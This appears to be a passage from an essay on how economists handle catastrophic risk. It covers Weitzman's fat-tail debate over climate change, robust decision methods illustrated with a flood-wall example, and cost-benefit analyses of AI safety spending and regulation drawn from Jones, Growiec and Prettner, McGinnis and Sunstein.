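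Nordhaus argues that even a fat tail may not be fat enough for Weitzman's result to hold, and that any firm upper limit on climate sensitivity would cut the tail off. He derives such a limit from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice data. Temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together over that period, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the correlation overstates how much warming the gas causes. He therefore uses the overstated figure, about 12°C, as a ceiling. He also criticises Weitzman for averaging the extreme percentiles of separate studies. If one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, averaging their percentiles gives far more uncertainty than pooling the data.

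Nordhaus then looks at past economic collapses in data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Declines of more than half in output per person account for 1.1% of country-years. He estimates that with a tail like the one in these data, expected marginal utility would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. This is weak evidence about the outcomes that worried Weitzman, because the most extreme observations all come from Liberia and the data include no collapse of the whole world economy.

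In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) responds to an earlier version of the critique. He agrees that an analyst can easily remove the infinity by capping the loss or cutting off the tail, but the answer then depends on where she sets the limit, and she has little basis for choosing. A ceiling on temperature doesn't solve this problem, because nobody knows how much welfare people would lose at 10°C of warming. Standard models take a formula that fits small temperature changes and extend it to large ones, and other formulas that fit equally well imply much stricter limits on emissions.

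He also argues by analogy with insurance. Suppose one expert tells a homeowner that fire insurance is unnecessary, another advises full cover, and both seem equally credible. She should lean toward buying it, because wrongly going without insurance would cost her far more than wrongly buying it. This is a good argument for some extra caution, but it doesn't settle how much to pay.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, examines the criticisms one by one. Several economists had objected that an infinite value for the first guaranteed unit of future consumption does not mean society should give up everything, since the value falls once society has set some consumption aside. Millner replies that nobody can guarantee consumption in a ruined climate. If cutting emissions only improves the odds, expected welfare may be infinitely bad at every level of spending.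 He accepts that physics may limit how much warming can occur by any given date. But the usual damage formulas imply that people would still be consuming something when the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood. If consumption hits zero at a lower temperature, the infinity can return despite the limit on warming.

Millner finds the objection about utility more convincing. Some utility functions stay finite at zero consumption, and for a plausible range of parameters they make policy fairly insensitive to the tail. Analysts then have to decide how bad a catastrophe would be, which is partly an ethical question. Surveys may not be enough to settle it, because the few people who are most averse to risk can dominate the total even if each person's utility is bounded.

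The two sides ended up closer than the word "dismal" suggests. Weitzman wanted economists to keep doing cost-benefit analysis, try many assumptions about extremes, and trust the conclusions that hold up across them. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus concludes that no universal rule determines when the method applies. Shulman and Thornley avoid the infinity by pricing each death at a fixed sum and counting only people alive today. This bound is defensible, but they chose it on political and moral grounds, and someone who also counts future generations would choose a much higher one.

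### Deep uncertainty and robust methods

Even with a bound on the loss, the analyst still needs a probability. *A survey of decision-making approaches for climate change adaptation* (Dittrich, Wreford and Moran, 2016) finds standard cost-benefit analysis hard to apply to measures such as flood defences, because the costs may be immediate and visible while the benefits are often uncertain. A follow-up, *A guide towards climate change adaptation in the livestock sector* (Dittrich, Wreford and colleagues, 2017), explains that past frequencies are a poor guide to probabilities because the current change in climate has no historical equivalent. The spread of results across climate models is no substitute, since the models share flaws. Analysts therefore face deep uncertainty, meaning that they do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the outcomes.

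The 2016 survey reviews several robust methods, which look for policies that do acceptably well across many possible futures. The simplest is to choose "no-regret" measures, which are worth having even if the climate stays as it is. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis under present conditions can identify them. Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures may qualify, since their benefits against ordinary pandemics could cover their cost. Another simple method is to shorten the time horizon, for instance by building cheaper structures that will be replaced sooner, so that planners don't have to forecast as far ahead.

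Portfolio analysis borrows the idea of spreading risk from finance. A dairy farmer could mix high-yielding cows that suffer in the heat with hardier cows that give less milk. For each target yield, the analyst finds the mix with the least risk. She needs to know how each breed would do in each climate and how their yields vary together. She also needs a probability for each climate, which she doesn't have under deep uncertainty.

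Real options analysis values the ability to wait and learn. A town might build a modest flood defence now and enlarge it if the climate turns out badly. In its full form, the method requires rainfall projections, models of river flow, probabilities of moving from one climate path to another, and specialist programming. Planners can also use it informally by drawing a decision tree. Dittrich, Rounsevell and Moran (2016), in *Top-down and bottom-up decision-making for climate change adaptation*, used a simplified version in a spreadsheet to plan tree planting against floods in the Scottish Borders. Their strategy was significantly cheaper than planting for the worst case. Wreford, Dittrich and van der Pol (2020), in *The added value of real options analysis for climate change adaptation*, suggest newer versions that compare scenarios without combining them into one precise expected value.

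Robust decision making, a method associated with the RAND Corporation, starts from a set of candidate strategies. Analysts choose a plausible range for each uncertain quantity, then simulate thousands or millions of futures without assigning probabilities to them. They look for the combinations of conditions in which each strategy fails, revise the strategies and test them again. The method gives decision-makers a set of trade-offs to consider rather than a single best strategy. *Adaptation Economics* (Wreford and Dittrich, 2013) describes a study of water supply in the western United States, in which the existing plan risked high costs. Strategies that included more groundwater storage and water recycling eliminated over 80% of the high-cost outcomes.

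The 2016 survey describes robust decision making as the most promising of these methods because analysts can apply it at different levels of complexity. The full version requires a lot of data and computing. Analysts can save effort by running fewer simulations, but they may then miss the least vulnerable strategy. They also have to judge which ranges are plausible, which brings back some of the subjectivity they avoided by leaving out probabilities.

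A robust strategy can also do worse than an alternative in the climate that occurs, and for many decisions the extra work of finding one isn't worthwhile. The 2017 guide finds ordinary cost-benefit analysis suitable for most of the farming measures it considers, such as changing animals' diets or moving herds, because farmers can reverse them quickly. It recommends robust methods mainly for measures that take a long time to plan or last for decades.

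Governments have been slow to use robust methods even where they seem to fit. Scottish guidance from 2019 endorses flood plans that can change with the climate and recommends real options analysis for climate-sensitive investments. Yet ClimateXChange's *Taking a managed adaptive approach to flood risk management planning in Scotland* found no adaptive plan in any of 42 approved flood schemes.

### Testing the dispute on a flood wall

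Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a flood wall, and the total cost of construction and damage depends on the future climate:

| | Mild future | Severe future |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 0 | 100 |
| Wall | 10 | 20 |

If the severe future has probability *p*, the expected cost is 100*p* without the wall and 10 + 10*p* with it. Cost-benefit analysis therefore favours the wall if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. The town doesn't need an exact probability. If experts' estimates range from 20% to 60%, the wall is worth building at any of them, but if they range from 5% to 30%, the town can't decide without narrowing the range.

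One robust rule uses no probabilities and minimizes the largest regret, meaning the extra cost of a choice compared with the best choice for the future that occurs. Without the wall, the largest regret is 80, in the severe future. With it, the largest regret is 10, in the mild one. The rule therefore favours building however unlikely the severe future is, even at a 1% chance, when the wall costs 10 and cuts the town's expected flood losses by only 0.9.

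The rule's result also depends on which futures the analyst includes. Suppose the analyst adds an unlikely future in which the wall traps water inside the town, so that total cost is 150 with the wall and 50 without. The largest regret from building is now 100, and the rule favours not building, however unlikely that future is. Deciding which futures are too improbable to include is a rough judgment of probability, much like Weitzman's choice of where to cut off the tail.

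A flexible option can make the two approaches agree. Suppose the town can spend 2 on foundations now and add the wall later, at the usual cost, if it learns that the climate is severe. The total cost is 2 in the mild future and 22 in the severe one. This option has the lowest expected cost for any *p* between 2.5% and 80%, and its largest regret is only 2.

Flexibility works here because the town learns what is coming in time to finish the wall. Weitzman doubted that the world could count on learning in time with climate change, since about 35% of the carbon dioxide people add to the air is still there after a century. A catastrophe that strikes without warning leaves even less time to learn.

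### Baron on ambiguity and precaution

In his 2017 paper, Baron defends acting on a best guess by arguing that ambiguity is a matter of perception. People feel it when they notice that they lack relevant information, but they always lack some of it.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. Yet someone who picks a colour by tossing a coin has exactly a 50% chance of winning with either urn.

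The town has no such symmetry. If its experts' estimates run from 5% to 30%, a small change in its best guess could reverse the decision. It still has to choose, and leaving the wall unbuilt minimizes expected cost only if the chance of a severe future is below 11%. Baron's approach at least makes that judgment explicit, so people can dispute it.

Weitzman is closer to Baron on this point than his theorem might suggest. He thinks expected utility already explains why unknown probabilities can call for caution, so a separate principle of ambiguity aversion may be unnecessary. But the best probability has to average over rival models. Suppose the town is 70% confident in a model that gives a 2% chance of the severe future, and 30% confident in one that gives 40%. Under the more likely model, the wall isn't worth its cost, but the weighted average chance is 13.4%, which is enough to justify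 building it.

Weitzman and Baron differ more over precaution. Weitzman describes his theorem as a "generalized precautionary principle", though he worries that a literal reading could halt all progress. Baron objects to the precautionary principle because delay can do harm. Precaution can also count against a remedy if it is applied consistently. Weitzman asks how to compare the fat tail of climate change with those of nuclear power and geoengineering, both proposed as responses to it.

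Baron makes an exception for judgments that people know to be biased. If the engineers have regularly underestimated floods, the town should not take their estimate of 8% at face value, and building the wall may be the better choice. To use this exception, a decision-maker has to know whether the estimates are too high or too low. The engineers can check theirs against a record of past floods, but forecasters of global catastrophe have no comparable record.

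## What cost-benefit analysis says about AI spending and regulation

Cost-benefit analysis can address two questions about AI: how much society should spend on making advanced AI safer if companies are going to build it anyway, and whether governments should slow or restrict its development. The second question is harder because a rule that delays a dangerous technology also delays any benefits it would bring, and the analyst has to count that loss.

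### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones begins by comparing AI risk to the COVID-19 pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI is at least that large, so similar spending might be worthwhile. Jones does not rely on the comparison, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

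He then models people who divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. For a rough lower bound, Jones takes *η* to be 0.01, so that 1% more spending would lower a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. He uses a typical value of a statistical life, $10 million, which is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so society should spend at least 1.8% of GDP. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

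The full model requires an assumption about how risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. If the danger is ten years away, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

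| Assumption changed | Optimal spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Jones also solved the model for 10 million random combinations of assumptions, with the initial risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, mostly where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, optimal spending falls to zero if spending is one-fifth as effective or if the initial risk is 0.1%. These figures come from a March 2025 draft. The abstract of the published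 chapter repeats the main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios.

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with a value of $10 million a life. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending the supposedly optimal 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. That spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, or about a quarter of the cost.

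The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the draft, which measures the value of life in years of consumption, while the spending lasts for a decade. When both are measured in years, even the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. The rough bound also shrinks, to 1.8% of a single year's GDP in total, or 0.18% a year over ten years.

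Safety spending may still be worthwhile after the correction, because the baseline's figure for its effectiveness is an assumption, and no data establish how much each dollar reduces risk. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme would cost about 1.4% of one year's US GDP, and they assume that it would cut the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On Jones's baseline curve, the same spending would cut the risk of extinction by about 0.005 percentage points. Their programme also covers pandemics and nuclear war, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. But a twentyfold difference in effectiveness is enough to make a project that would comfortably pass a cost-benefit test fail it by a wide margin.

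Jones's curve may also be inaccurate for the first few billion dollars of spending. He sets its slope by asking what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve, far more than a government would try to spend. If a small field still has cheap, useful work to do, early spending could be many times more effective than the curve implies.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones's earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), considers how much risk people should accept if AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. With logarithmic utility, the acceptable risk is about a third. With stronger risk aversion, it drops to 2% or less, because people who are already well off gain little from consuming more and would lose everything by dying.

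The acceptable risk rises again, to about 25%, if AI also halves mortality, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. If AI doubled everyone's remaining life from 40 years to 80, people who valued every year equally would accept up to a 50% risk of immediate death, since their expected years of life would be no lower than before. Discounting the later years lowers that figure. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on whether AI would deliver the medical gains and whether people could get them in a safer way.

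Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a more extreme kind of AI, which automates all human work and takes over the economy's main decisions. They assume that the economy would grow by 30% a year with this AI and 1.75% without it, and they discount future wellbeing at 3%. They also assume that everyone would die at once if the AI's goals conflicted with human flourishing. They then calculate the highest risk of extinction that a welfare-maximizing planner would accept, which depends on risk aversion, Weitzman's η.

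| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a risk aversion of 1.5, which fits most studies of how individuals behave. At that level, the planner would reject AI even on the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, who put the risk at 0.38%. If the danger kept growing along with consumption, the planner would never build AI. The acceptable risk falls sharply as risk aversion rises from 1 to 1.5 because any value above 1 puts a ceiling on utility that no amount of growth can exceed.

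How close people already are to the ceiling on utility matters just as much, and this depends on where the model sets zero utility. It does so at some minimum level of consumption, where a person is no better off alive than dead. The numbers in the table imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this puts them within half a percent of the ceiling, so further growth can barely raise their utility.

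It also makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption. A value of $10 million a life, spread over 40 remaining years, makes a year worth only about 4.5 years of consumption. Resetting the minimum to match that figure, with everything else unchanged, raises the highest acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 20%. The 20% figure still relies on growth of 30% a year, so it isn't a sensible limit. But the 0.28% figure is weak evidence for stopping AI, because it assumes a value of life about a hundred times the one governments use.

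Growiec and Prettner also ask what people should pay to remove the risk if nobody can stop AI. Under logarithmic utility, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5% of all consumption, every year, forever. They call the underinvestment "colossal", citing an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. But the 87.5% figure is for removing the risk completely, which no known programme would do. A better reason to think that spending was too low is that even 0.18% of GDP, the corrected version of Jones's rough bound, is about $50 billion a year for the United States alone, a thousand times the 2020 estimate.

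### What a delay would cost

These models compare building AI with never building it, but a government is more likely to consider a delay. A delay only postpones AI's benefits, and it can be worthwhile if safety research catches up in the meantime.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay in AI would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. About 1% of people die each year. If AI would halve that rate, 0.5% of the population would die because of a one-year delay. Counting lives alone, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.5 percentage points. But most of the people AI would save are old. If they would gain ten years each on average, and the average person would lose 40 years to extinction, then counting years of life instead, the delay needs to cut the risk by only about 0.125 points.

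If AI would not reduce mortality, the cost of delay is lost income. Suppose waiting a year costs the United States 1% of GDP, or about $280 billion. At $10 million a life, that equals 28,000 deaths, and cutting the risk by less than 0.01 percentage points would offset it. The break-even point for the same delay can therefore vary more than fiftyfold, depending on how much AI would improve health.

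### The argument against regulating now

In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*, the legal scholar McGinnis (2022) argues that there is an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk at present. He expects AI to bring large and certain benefits, while experts disagree about whether it threatens humanity at all. He also doubts that regulation would work, because regulators could not tell which lines of research are dangerous and so would hold back useful work. He adds that national rules might give hostile countries an advantage, and that no international agreement could be enforced because governments cannot verify what researchers elsewhere are doing. He would rather wait until regulators know more, and subsidise the development of safe AI in the meantime.

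A speculative risk could outweigh a certain benefit if the potential loss is large enough, so McGinnis's contrast between the two supports his conclusion less than he suggests. He gives reasons to think catastrophe is unlikely, but an analyst would still have to multiply its probability by the size of the loss.

His case for waiting has also weakened with time. It rests partly on the claim that the dangers are not imminent, and he published it a few months before the release of ChatGPT. By April 2026, according to Growiec and Prettner, the median forecast on the site Metaculus was that AI able to automate all human work would arrive in 2032. As Weitzman feared with climate change, better information may come too late to use. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, disputes the related argument that governments should wait until someone can quantify AI's risks. It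 notes that regulators in other fields have also had to deal with dangers that nobody could quantify exactly.

McGinnis's doubts about whether regulation would work are harder to answer, because they concern effectiveness, which Jones had to assume. A rule that burdens harmless and dangerous research alike could sacrifice a great deal for a tiny cut in risk, and it could increase the risk if it moved development to less careful countries. These doubts apply less to the policy McGinnis prefers, subsidies for safe AI. Such subsidies are a form of safety spending, so he and Jones want much the same thing there.

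### Precaution without a full weighing

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) reply to McGinnis that governments should not weigh all the costs and benefits. They argue that international law obliges states to regulate AI's threat to human survival even while scientists disagree about that threat. They rely mainly on the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under that principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage.

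Cost-effectiveness analysis is narrower than cost-benefit analysis because the analyst takes a safety goal as given and looks only for the cheapest way to reach it. If mandatory testing and a limit on the size of AI models would both cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the government should choose whichever costs less. It can make that choice without putting a value on a life or estimating AI's total benefits.

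Somebody still has to choose the goal. If the goal is to remove the risk altogether, the cheapest effective measure may be to stop developing advanced AI, which would give up all of its benefits. Druzin and colleagues come close to this in saying that governments should keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand their potential harms, including any threat to humanity's existence. Few new technologies could meet that standard. A less demanding goal would let more products through, but the government would then have to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for the benefits, the weighing that Druzin and colleagues hoped to avoid.

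Druzin and colleagues cite Sunstein for support. He argued in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that precaution has a legitimate place when a risk is potentially catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. He is more guarded in *Maximin* (2020), where he calls the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but attractive in some conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

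*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein 2024) applies this thinking to AI. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is deep uncertainty in which people can at least list the possible outcomes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, defended maximin for cases that meet three conditions: no reliable probabilities are available, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about what they would give up to avoid it. AI may meet the first two, but Sunstein thinks eliminating its worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". He adds that earlier writers applied the same reasoning to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, examples that now look badly out of date.

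Sunstein thinks officials should still consider the worst case, asking how much worse it is than the other bad outcomes and what they would lose by ruling it out. They can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities, so he thinks a crude form of cost-benefit balancing is still possible. Suppose a new technology would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. Maximin implies a ban, but a country that can easily afford to lose $10 million should allow the technology.

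Break-even analysis, as in the flood wall example, can also help. Sunstein would adopt a rule if even its lowest possible benefit exceeds its cost. But the method fails when the ranges of possible costs and benefits are both too wide. For example, a technology might do no harm or wipe out humanity, and might bring no benefits or trillions of dollars' worth. A proposal to ban advanced AI is close to this case.

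Suppose that requiring developers to test AI systems and report accidents costs $1 billion a year. If a life is valued at $10 million, the rule must prevent 100 expected deaths a year to break even. Extinction would kill all 330 million Americans, so reducing the yearly risk by 1 in 3.3 million would be enough. Someone who takes the danger at all seriously could easily believe that the rule would do this. But the same reasoning would justify almost any cheap rule, including one that does nothing, because no one can measure so small a change in risk. It is more useful to find out whether the rule would reduce the danger at all or only move the work to less careful developers.
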